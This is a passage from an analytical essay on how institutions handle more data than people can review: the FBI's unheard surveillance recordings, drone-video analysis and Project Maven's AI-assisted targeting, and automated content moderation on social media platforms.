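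Limited storage also filtered recordings by accident. When a field office's system filled up, it automatically deleted recordings in a set order, including some that nobody had heard, to make room for new ones. The FBI kept copies on optical disks, so the recordings were not destroyed. But the archive did not show which ones linguists had reviewed, and staff would not know to retrieve a missing recording unless an agent noticed a gap. In 2004 the auditors found that three of eight offices might have lost unheard Al Qaeda recordings from their systems this way. In 2005 they found no such deletions in counterterrorism cases, but six of the eight offices they tested had deleted unheard counterintelligence recordings.

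Triage should find important calls more often than random selection would, but the FBI ranked cases rather than individual calls. An important call in a minor case had to wait because nobody could know it was important without listening to it.

The ranking did not work smoothly either. The FBI sorted its counterterrorism cases into five priority levels. In March 2005 it reported a backlog of 8,354 hours, with 72% in the second-highest level and 27% in the third. Strict triage would leave most of the backlog in the lowest levels, unless those levels held very little material. The public audit does not give the amount collected at each level. Inspector General Glenn Fine later told Congress that the 2005 audit had found the FBI was not translating high-priority material in line with its national priorities (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, 2010).

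An auditor could measure the size of this unplanned filter, an advantage it had over most planned ones. The FBI intended people to listen to the recordings, so each unheard hour counted as unfinished work. Congress could learn roughly how many hours were waiting and whether the number was rising. The public has no such figures for the messages that GCHQ's analysts leave unopened. But nobody could tell from the FBI's count how many of the unheard hours mattered.

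### The FBI's objections

The FBI argued that the count exaggerated the problem and that the backlog did not include the most important recordings. Its *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) quoted the auditors' finding that none of the counterterrorism audio backlog in March 2005 was in the highest-priority cases. The claim about the backlog was correct at the time, although the same audit found that some high-priority recordings had waited longer than 24 hours.

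The Inspector General reported in 2009 that the FBI had not reviewed significant portions of the audio and electronic files in its two highest-priority categories. Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*, a news summary of the audit, mentions 740 hours of unheard recordings in two of the highest-priority counterterrorism investigations in 2008. Those recordings were in English, so a shortage of translators does not explain why they went unheard.

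The dispute over counting was mainly about counterterrorism audio. In the FBI's raw data, the backlog grew from about 8,600 hours in 2003 to nearly 47,000 in 2008. After removing duplicates, recordings from inactive cases or expired court orders, and English-only recordings, the FBI counted 4,770 hours. The *Department of Justice Statement for the Record* (2010) puts the remaining backlog at just over 0.5% of all counterterrorism audio collected since August 2002. The raw figure would be about 5%.

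Fine accepted some of the deductions, but nobody had verified them and they covered only one of the FBI's systems. He thought the true number lay somewhere in the wide range between the two figures. Even 47,000 hours of terrorism recordings is only about 4% of the 1.2 million hours that went unheard. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, puts the counterintelligence share at 1.1 million hours.

In 2005 the FBI said that it stored many of its unheard counterintelligence recordings and would translate them only if other information suggested they were important. It said that others were noise or unintelligible speech. Contractors at the Washington field office had removed almost 30,000 unintelligible calls in April 2004 alone, saving linguists more than 1,800 hours of listening, but the FBI could not say how much of the backlog was noise or unintelligible speech. By 2010 the Justice Department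 was stating openly that the FBI lacked the resources to review all its counterintelligence audio and expected to leave some of the lower-priority material unheard.

Like the NSA's stored call records, an archive of unheard recordings helps more with investigating known suspects than with finding spies nobody yet suspects. Leaving the recordings unheard is also hard to reconcile with a goal of reviewing everything.

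Savage (2009), in *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says*, noted that the audit gave no case in which the backlog made the FBI slow to detect a potential terrorist. This is only mildly reassuring, because evidence of such a failure might be in a recording that nobody had heard.

### Electronic files and machine translation

The FBI was more willing to delegate the review of electronic files, such as emails and web pages. Savage reported that the intake of these files nearly tripled in 2008, but the 46 million files he attributes to that year are the Inspector General's total for three years. The Justice Department said that automated tools selected which files people should review, and that reviewing and translating every file manually would waste money.

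According to Talking Points Memo, 72% of the unreviewed electronic files were in English, so language was not the main obstacle. If each of the 46 million files took as long to review as a page of foreign text, the FBI's planning standard implies about 920 linguist-years of work, or about 300 full-time reviewers for three years. Most of the files were probably not worth that expense, so automated selection was a reasonable choice, though not a strictly necessary one.

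Once the FBI relied on these tools, it no longer regarded every unopened file as unfinished work. The Inspector General counted 14.2 million unreviewed files, but the Justice Department objected to the suggestion that people should have reviewed them. The department did not say how many important files the tools had missed.

Much less is public about software for processing the FBI's recordings. In 2005 the FBI planned a new system for managing them that would support technology its existing systems lacked, and in 2010 the Justice Department mentioned "new tools and protocols" for counterintelligence audio without describing them. Speech recognition and machine translation have improved greatly since then, and could produce at least a rough transcript of every recording for staff to search. There appear to be no public figures on how much audio the FBI now transcribes or translates with software,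 or on how often the software misses the coded remarks that linguists were hired to catch.

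## Drone video, from unwatched footage to targets proposed by machine

The US Air Force required at least one analyst to watch a drone's video continuously whenever the drone was filming, a stricter standard than the FBI managed to keep for its recordings. Troops might need to act within minutes on what the camera showed, so video left for later review was of little use to them. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), RAND, a research organisation that works for the Air Force, asked how the service could keep to this rule as it added more cameras.

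### Staffing one patrol

The Air Force counted its Predator and Reaper drones in patrols. One patrol meant keeping watch over an area or a mission around the clock, which takes several aircraft in turn. Pilots and camera operators controlled them by satellite from bases such as Creech in Nevada, while analysts at other bases studied the video. RAND lists up to 192 people for a single patrol:

| Work | People |
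|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft and operating the cameras remotely | 49 |
| Launching, landing and maintaining the aircraft near the war zone | 59 |
| Turning what the sensors collect into intelligence | 84 |

The 84 included 30 video analysts and 23 analysts of intercepted signals. These numbers allow for shifts, leave and illness, so far fewer than 30 people were watching video at any moment. The official standard was seven people per video crew, but most sites managed with three or four. One watched the screen, one relayed what the crew saw to the pilot and the troops, and one supervised.

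### The wide-area cameras

An ordinary drone camera shows perhaps a few hundred square metres of ground. In 2011 the Air Force began fitting some Reaper drones with Gorgon Stare, which films several square kilometres at once, though at only two frames a second. It can send out ten or more close-up views, each roughly equal to an ordinary drone's picture. A planned successor, ARGUS, would film more than 100 square kilometres and send out 65 views.

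The number of views was due to rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. RAND calculated that giving each of 3,900 views its own crew of 30 analysts would take 117,000 people, about a third of everyone on active duty in the Air Force. RAND called this a fictitious "scare number" and used it to show that the service could not staff each view as though it were a separate drone. Using the smaller crews that most sites really had would only halve the total.

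The number became popular anyway. Lieutenant General Larry James, then in charge of Air Force intelligence and surveillance, told a conference in 2013 that the service had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015. "And obviously, we're not going to do that", he added, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR* (2013). The comparison is a little unfair, because the 6,000 analysts handled several kinds of intelligence and RAND's total was for video alone.

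Most of the projected video would also have come from cameras that the Air Force had not yet bought and could choose not to buy. Sixty patrols with a 65-view camera each would produce 3,900 views, so the projected total implies putting one on nearly all of the 65 planned patrols. In October 2013 only a few Reapers carried Gorgon Stare, and the Air Force had put some of the project's funding on hold. With ordinary cameras, the same 65 patrols would have needed 1,950 video analysts, a large number but one that an air force of 332,000 people could supply.

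Even 117,000 analysts would have missed most of what the new cameras filmed. If each of ARGUS's 65 views covered 1,000 square metres, together they would show less than a thousandth of the 100 square kilometres the camera filmed. The full image was too large to transmit live to the analysts' bases, so somebody had to choose where to look before analysts saw any footage, much as GCHQ chooses which internet links to process.

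### Ways to manage with fewer analysts

RAND looked for ideas in two industries that watch a great deal of video: security cameras and reality television.

RAND concluded that the Air Force was right to give each screen its own analyst, at least for video that somebody had to watch live. Assigning several screens to each analyst, as is often done with security guards, would save staff, but RAND found British experiments from the early 1970s in which people missed more incidents when they watched several screens. Volunteers watched staged footage of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious, such as a prisoner taking too much interest in an outside wall. They caught every incident with one screen, 83% to 84% with four or nine, and 64% or less with sixteen. They also did worse in the second hour than in the first.

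Reality television was a more encouraging comparison. Its crews work for weeks on tight budgets, and everyone in the control room can see all the pictures. RAND recommended a similar shared display for Air Force crews, a searchable database of video and still images, and a common vocabulary for the text chats between crews, analysts and troops.

The Air Force assigned a fixed crew to each aircraft, even when little was happening below. RAND's most ambitious proposal was to assign crews to areas of the ground instead, and to keep a pool of analysts who could go wherever the need was greatest. Under this triage, some video would go unwatched in real time, but people would decide which. RAND also advised planners to start from the intelligence that commanders needed, not from the number of views the cameras could supply.

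RAND expected that software would eventually screen some of the video and alert analysts to the interesting parts, but considered it unready in 2012. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, a companion study by Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), recommended tools that direct analysts to significant frames. It also called for standard tests on footage where the right answers are already known, which can show what a tool misses as well as what it finds.

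### The Uruzgan strike and the overload explanation

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed civilians. The US military put the dead at up to 16, and press reports gave higher figures. A *New York Times* article later attributed the mistake to information overload. Enough of the official record is public to check how well this explanation fits.

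Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* describes an operation in which a Special Forces team landed before dawn with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to search a village for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for almost four hours while image analysts in Florida watched the same video. The analysts reported children near the vehicles more than once. The crew disputed this, and after some negotiation the children were relabelled "adolescents", a category that did less to restrain an attack. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took it as proof that they were Taliban.

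When the helicopters fired, the vehicles were 21 kilometres from the village and had been driving away from it for almost three hours. Nobody found weapons in the wreckage. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban has persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety.

*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that the crew had to watch the video while keeping up with dozens of text and radio exchanges. Officials said the reports of children got lost among these messages. An unnamed senior officer said the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

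Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main official inquiry, named four causes, none of them overload: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to attack, and ill-defined terminology. He found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was harmless, and called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). But in a summary published by its news service, DVIDS, the military also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who conducted a second investigation, concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's part.

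Holder goes further than Otto, arguing that commentators misread the strike when they explain it from the transcript of the crew's conversations, which contains only what the crew said and heard. The decision to attack seems to have surprised the crew, which suggests that other people made it for reasons the transcript leaves out. This is also a problem for the overload explanation, which starts from what was happening to the crew in Nevada.

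The crew probably had too many conversations to follow, but there were enough people to watch the video. Two teams were watching one drone's footage of one group of vehicles. The analysts found and reported the crucial fact, but the crew disputed it, and the command posts did not correct them. There was also time to think, because the ground commander waited several hours before attacking. Software that was better at spotting children would have produced another report, which the crew could also have disputed. RAND's simpler proposal, a common vocabulary, would at least have addressed one of McHale's four causes.

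### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its public purpose was to use AI to analyse drone video. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Drone video seemed to qualify. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the totals into spreadsheets. Allen reported that most of the sensor data "just disappears" without anyone looking at it, although the department had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years. (RAND's rule that somebody must watch everything applied to the Air Force's live video. Allen was describing the whole department,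 including the Army's drones.)

The journalist Katrina Manson interviewed Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, on Fridays for a year. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from a 2026 book on the subject, she writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. If so, the unwatched video was a real problem, but it also gave them a convenient way to introduce a technology they wanted for other reasons.

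Maven used software called an object detector to analyze video. People first labeled what was in more than 150,000 images. A neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, then learned from these images to find similar objects in new ones. The detector examines each frame of a video separately, as a still image. Like many filters, such detectors usually mark only what scores above a threshold.

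When a detector examines each frame separately, an object whose score is close to the threshold will pass in one frame and fail in the next, so its mark flickers. If the detector finds a parked truck in 80% of frames, then at 30 frames a second the mark will be missing from six frames every second.

Maven's detectors reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The marks on the video flickered, the software marked far too many things, and it worked badly with the base's older computers. The special operations staff soon disconnected it. That same month, Allen reported strong praise from intelligence analysts who used Maven against Islamic State. These may have been different users, and Allen was writing within weeks of the launch.

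The team then sent a contractor who understood the analysts' job to work alongside them. Among other things, they had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts began to use the software again, and during a live raid it marked someone hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

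A precision below 50% can be acceptable if users can easily dismiss the false alarms. In Somalia, analysts could not do this at first because the false alarms appeared on top of the video they were trying to watch. Precision also matters much more once people start to act on the detections. There seem to be no public figures on the detector's recall, so outsiders can't tell how many people or vehicles it missed.

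### From marking objects to proposing targets

Google had supplied some of Maven's software but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor then persuaded Palantir, a data analysis company, to build what became the Maven Smart System, which shows Maven's detections on one screen with maps, video and other intelligence. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters based at Fort Bragg, began testing how the system could directly help choose targets.

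After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used the system to help the Ukrainians. It sent them "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting Russia directly. These often included a slightly imprecise location, an elevation and a time. On some days the corps sent 70. The record was 267 in a day, or about one every five and a half minutes.

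The machine's job had changed from marking possible trucks in video an analyst was already watching to supplying points of interest where an artillery crew might fire. There were still several people between the detection and the shot, and the Ukrainians decided whether to take it, but detections now helped determine which places they considered. The same detections served for both surveillance and targeting, so nobody needed to announce a switch from one to the other.

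An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding large language models raised it to 5,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason, though the military said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Manson reported that one of these tools was the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's language model Claude.

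Every branch of the US military now uses the system, which draws on more than 150 sources of data and the work of more than 50 companies. NATO began using its own version in 2025. Earlier in 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that the system would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

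### Where the saved time went

Allen predicted in 2017 that automation would free analysts from counting cars to do more valuable work. Targeting now appears to need far fewer people. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) relays a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former head of the geospatial agency, that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

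A military that needs a hundredth of the staff to find the same number of targets can use the people it frees up to examine each target much more closely, or it can find many more targets. Judging by the published numbers, the US military seems to have mainly found more targets. With 20 people on duty around the clock, there are 480 hours of work a day. That is nearly five hours per target for 100 targets, 29 minutes for 1,000, and less than six minutes for 5,000. These figures illustrate how quickly the time per target shrinks if the staff does not grow with the output. They are not estimates for the war with Iran, which certainly involved more than 20 people.

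The military may have done both, and each target may now get better scrutiny because the software gathers evidence faster. To find out, outsiders would need to know how long officers spend on each target and how many separate sources they check. The military has published the number of targets but apparently not these figures.

Drone video was a stream of pictures that somebody had to deal with, but in targeting the machine itself proposes many of the targets, and commanders decide how many to ask for. Nobody outside the US military required it to review 1,000 a day. If officers lack time to check the targets, the earlier decision to let a machine propose them is partly responsible. Hitting more targets also does not necessarily win a war. Manson pointed out in April that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran despite the number it had hit.

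### What an officer approves

Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than American military leaders' frequent assurance that there will always be a human in the loop. When Manson visited the people developing the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, they said humans had been involved at six points in the decision cycle. The software was replacing them at three points, and at another they were becoming supervisors. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

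One officer told Manson what agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions was like: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the officer may have been confirming obvious targets, such as a row of tanks, and other people may have examined each item afterwards. But a log of those approvals would look the same if the officer had examined nothing, a problem Romanchuk and Bondar described in software review. An approval is a real check only if the officer has time to consult evidence other than the machine's conclusion and sometimes rejects a proposal. An officer who looks only at a picture with the box already drawn can easily catch a glaring error, but is also exposed to automation bias. The share of proposals that officers reject would help show whether they are checking, especially if someone occasionally inserted a proposal known to be wrong.

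An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars gave a blunter account of approving targets from Lavender, a system that at one stage listed 37,000 people in Gaza for their apparent links to Hamas. The source said they spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The number of targets alone does not explain such short reviews. Forty officers working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each name, 30 times as long, and finished in under three weeks, though even ten minutes may well be too little to decide whether to kill somebody.

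Checking the approvals afterwards is also difficult. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later acknowledged killing a civilian. The chief technology officer of US Central Command, which ran the strike, said at the time that Maven's computer vision helped identify targets. When Airwars asked about this strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had meant.

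In principle, such systems could make investigations easier. Manson has heard the argument that because the systems tag every piece of data, somebody could trace each decision back to its sources. That would be much better than relying on a few officers' memories. But if the military cannot say which strikes used the software, it cannot compare those strikes with others to measure whether the software makes mistakes more or less likely.

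### Whether AI reduces civilian harm

Supporters of military AI say that it will make strikes more precise. This is plausible, since some civilian deaths happen because people fail to see something. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* finds many points in a military operation where AI might help protect civilians. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians. One member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project, but nobody can test that. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

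The designers' aims also matter. According to Inside Story, an Australian magazine, the Maven team mainly wanted to prevent soldiers' deaths and seems to have given little attention to civilian casualties. A system designed to find threats to soldiers could be very good at that without being any better at recognising a family in a car.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a possible example. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said that he was on his way home from work with two friends, both of whom died. The US military rejected this account. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the fatal mistake was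 about who was in it, much as in Uruzgan.

Shabibi also made the first broad attempt to look for an effect on civilians. The investigation compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike and the last column follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
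|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

Shabibi correctly concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the figures don't show that Maven increased the harm either. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. Any of these changes could explain the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the operators in Somalia had disconnected Maven for some of the period.

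The earlier period also had only about nine harmful strikes, or one in seven, so a few bad incidents could change the averages a lot. It is hard to tell who carried out a strike, because several countries' forces operate in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the Airwars data an important source but warns about inferring an American role from vague official references to international partners.

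Still, the table separates the number of strikes from how deadly each one was, which arguments about precision tend to confuse. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and a smaller part from each strike being deadlier on average. If AI made every strike a quarter less deadly to civilians but doubled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would still rise by half. A military that wants to show its software protects civilians therefore needs to publish the total harm as well as the accuracy of each strike.

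That has become less likely in Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The US had launched at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by 1 December, more than two-thirds as many as Airwars recorded in the two years after Maven arrived.

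## How social media companies came to remove posts that no person has read

Unlike the recordings the FBI left unheard, a social media post waiting for review is usually visible to other users, because most platforms publish posts before checking them. A backlog therefore exposes users to harmful posts. On the largest platforms, machines now remove most of the posts that break the rules, often before any person has read them.

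Facebook's first moderators were volunteers, Harvard students who handled complaints until tens of thousands had piled up. The company made its first permanent hire for the job in late 2005, and by 2009, 150 of its 850 employees were moderating posts one at a time. As the site grew, the company turned to outside contractors, who might spend only seconds on each complaint. Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, tells this history in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018) and calls the result industrial moderation.

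### The path of a post

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, sets out a typical sequence, though companies differ in the details. The report draws partly on discussions with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube.

The first check looks for copies of material the company has already banned. Software turns each upload into a hash, a short string of data that identifies it, and compares this with a database of hashes of banned material. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) explains that the ordinary hashes used in computer security don't work for this because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different hash. Platforms instead use perceptual hashes, which record features such as the corners in an image and so change little when somebody crops the picture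 or adds a watermark. If the hash matches, the software blocks the upload without needing a person to look at it, though somebody usually judged the original.

In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Over the next 24 hours, people tried to upload the video to Facebook about 1.5 million times, and software blocked some 1.2 million of those attempts. Facebook had added fingerprints of about 800 versions to a database that it shares with other companies. At 500 copies a day each, 3,000 moderators would have needed the whole day to check the copies of this one video. About 300,000 copies still got past the first check. (The true recall was probably a little below 80%, since copies that Facebook never found are not in the total.)

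Matching is harder when a small change alters the meaning. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes three images: one with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that image, and a version in which two changed words make the headline true. Loose matching removes the true version along with the false one, while strict matching misses the screenshot.

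New material has no fingerprint to match, so companies use a classifier, a model trained on posts that people have labelled, to estimate how likely each new post is to break a rule. Many platforms then apply two thresholds. If the classifier scores posts from 0 to 100, for example, the company might automatically remove everything above 95 and send everything between 70 and 95 to a moderator.

| Stage | What happens | Must a person take part? |
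|---|---|---|
| Upload matches a banned item | Software blocks it | No |
| Score above the higher threshold | Software removes it | No |
| Score between the thresholds | The post joins a queue, usually staying visible but perhaps shown to fewer people | Yes, for a decision |
| Score below the lower threshold | The post stays up unless somebody reports it | No |
| A user reports the post | Software settles the report or sends it to the queue | Not always |
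| The author appeals | The company reconsiders | Depends on the company and the law |

The queue is too long for moderators to review posts in the order they arrive, because a harmful post could reach millions of people while they dealt with older and milder ones. Meta ranks posts by how severe the harm might be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Moderators used to spend most of their time on users' reports, many of which were about harmless posts. Meta's software now decides and closes some of those reports without a person's involvement.

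The share of removals that are fully automated varies greatly with the kind of rule. In late 2022, fully automated tools removed 99% of the posts that Pinterest took down as spam, but only 3% of those it took down for self-harm and harmful behaviour, according to figures Ofcom cites.

In 2018 Facebook said that its tool for detecting support for terrorism removed posts automatically only when its confidence was high enough to make it more accurate than human reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues found this claim strange, because the tool would be judged against the answers of specialist reviewers. The claim can still make sense if the company compares both the tool and its ordinary, hurried reviewers with a more careful panel. But outsiders did not know whether anyone audited the tool or what error rate Facebook considered acceptable.

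### Why rare errors become routine

In 2014 Twitter was handling about 500 million tweets a day. Del Harvey, then its head of trust and safety, pointed out that at that scale "a one-in-a-million chance happens 500 times a day". Harvey added that if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the rest would still come to roughly 150,000 a month.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. A filter that wrongly removed only one tweet in a million would still make 500 mistakes a day, or about 180,000 a year. Real systems have much higher error rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, relays the counts behind that percentage. Over three months, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million posts on Facebook and 16.2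 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

Each of those users may reasonably feel that a person should have looked at their post. Gillespie observes that moderation feels personal to users but is a matter of logistics to the company. A content policy manager at Facebook told him that everything imaginable happens every week on a large enough network, so no case is unusual. The manager's job was to write rules for categories of posts, and a company can run a system of such rules well by its own standards while treating thousands of people absurdly.

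### Spring 2020, when the moderators went home

In March 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic emptied the offices where most moderators worked. Companies were reluctant to let contractors review disturbing or private material at home, so review capacity fell within days. Ofcom notes that some companies relied on automatic removal as a result. This was close to a natural experiment, because an outside event abruptly reduced human review and researchers could observe what followed.

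A company that uses two thresholds and loses its moderators can either lower the threshold for automatic removal, which takes down more harmless posts, or leave it alone, which keeps more harmful posts waiting for review. YouTube openly chose to remove too much rather than too little. It warned in March that software would take down some videos without human review, and said it would generally not issue strikes (penalties that can lead to a user losing their channel) for those removals.

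YouTube's published figures show what happened next:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The jump in removals is weaker evidence than the success rate of appeals, because YouTube's totals vary a lot from quarter to quarter. It had removed 9 million videos in the same months of 2019. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but they were twice as likely to win in the second, so the removals they contested had become less accurate.

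The total number of mistaken removals is harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstatements are about 1.4% of the quarter's removals, which is a minimum because many people with a good case never appeal. If half of all removals had been mistaken, as half of the appealed ones were, the total would have been about 5.7 million. The actual number is probably well below that, since people whose videos plainly broke the rules had less reason to appeal.

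In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was giving more of the work back to people because they were better at nuanced decisions. YouTube removed 7.9 million videos from July to September. The reversal was only partial because machines could act faster. More than half of the videos removed in the spring had come down before anyone watched them.

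Facebook's experience was different. These are its counts of posts that it removed or otherwise acted on:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,000 | 1 million |

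Facebook acted on more than twice as much hate speech while moderators were away. It had just extended its automatic detection to more languages, which explains at least part of the rise, and the amount stayed high when moderators returned. In the other two categories, enforcement fell sharply and then recovered. Facebook said it relied on people to review such material, and it had too few of them. There is no reason to think that Instagram users posted four-fifths less about self-harm that spring, so many posts that would normally have been removed presumably stayed up.

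Facebook's appeal figures don't show how accurately it removed posts. It had so few reviewers that it often could not offer appeals, so the numbers of appeals and restored posts fell. A company that looked only at those numbers would have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

Lockdowns also changed what people posted and watched, so the experiment was not a clean one. Still, it suggests that in 2020 machines could replace moderators for some rules, though with more wrongful removals, but not yet for others.

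### Whether scale forced the change

Companies usually explain automation by the quantity of posts. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that people post billions of items every day, too many for thousands of reviewers to check. Gillespie questioned this kind of explanation in a 2020 article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*. He argued that the size of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube makes automation seem desirable and even inevitable, but that it is not clear anyone should automate moderation judgments, even if the technology worked.

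A platform's size depends partly on its owner's decisions. A company chooses to expand into countries whose languages its moderators don't speak, to publish posts before checking them, and to apply one set of rules to everyone. An early web forum could leave hard cases to people who knew one another, and Reddit still leaves much of its moderation to volunteers who run their own communities. A single worldwide rulebook turns moderation into billions of similar decisions, which suits a machine. In Gillespie's view, if a platform has grown too large to moderate well, that could be a reason to limit its growth.

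People who work in moderation make similar complaints. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 professionals from technology companies and civil society. Blackwell concludes that the pursuit of rapid growth undermines moderation, that companies chronically underinvest in safety, and that their attempts to write universal rules produce vague policies centred on Western countries. The 33 participants are not a representative sample of a profession that its trade association puts at over 100,000 people, but they know the systems first-hand.

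Meta counts "hundreds of billions" of posts and other items a quarter. Even if that means only 200 billion, reviewing them all would, by a rough estimate, take more than four million moderators at 500 items a day each. No company will hire that many, so the volume forces a platform of this size to let machines do the first screening.

Reading only the posts that the machine flags for removal is a much smaller job. The error counts and error rates for late 2025 imply roughly 490 million removals in the quarter, or 5.3 million a day. Reading those would take about 10,700 moderators, or 15,000 allowing for days off. Meta has reported a safety and security workforce of 40,000, though many of those people do other work. The estimate could be far too low, because Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, disclosed that in late 2021 the company was making about 100 million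 "enforcement attempts" a day. Reading all of those would take 200,000 people. For removals alone, though, having a person read each post first looks possible but expensive.

Paying people to read every post before it is removed would often be a poor use of money. Much of what platforms remove is spam, and few people would want a person to read every fake advertisement before it came down. Ofcom adds that once software puts the worst posts at the top of the queue, each extra moderator works on less harmful material, so companies may see diminishing returns from hiring.

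The need for speed justifies removing unread posts better than the volume of posts does. Even with 3,000 moderators standing by after the Christchurch attack, each copy of the video would have been visible until someone reviewed it. Germany's 2017 law on hate speech and a European code of conduct also set removal deadlines so short that, according to Gorwa and colleagues, platforms effectively had to automate detection.

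Reviewing posts also harms moderators. Blackwell describes outsourced workers who review hundreds of items a day for low wages and are constantly exposed to objectionable material. No one benefits when a person has to confirm again that a known image shows a child being abused.

These replies are most persuasive for copies of known material and for severe, obvious violations. They are much less persuasive for an ambiguous insult or a video from a war zone. While such a post waits for a moderator's decision, the platform can limit the damage by showing it to fewer people. Gillespie's objection is strongest for these posts, because the company could pay moderators to judge them and has decided how much to spend on that.

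### What automation hides

Gorwa and colleagues accept that automated moderation will continue, but they argue that making it more accurate would not fix some of its worst problems and might make them harder to see.

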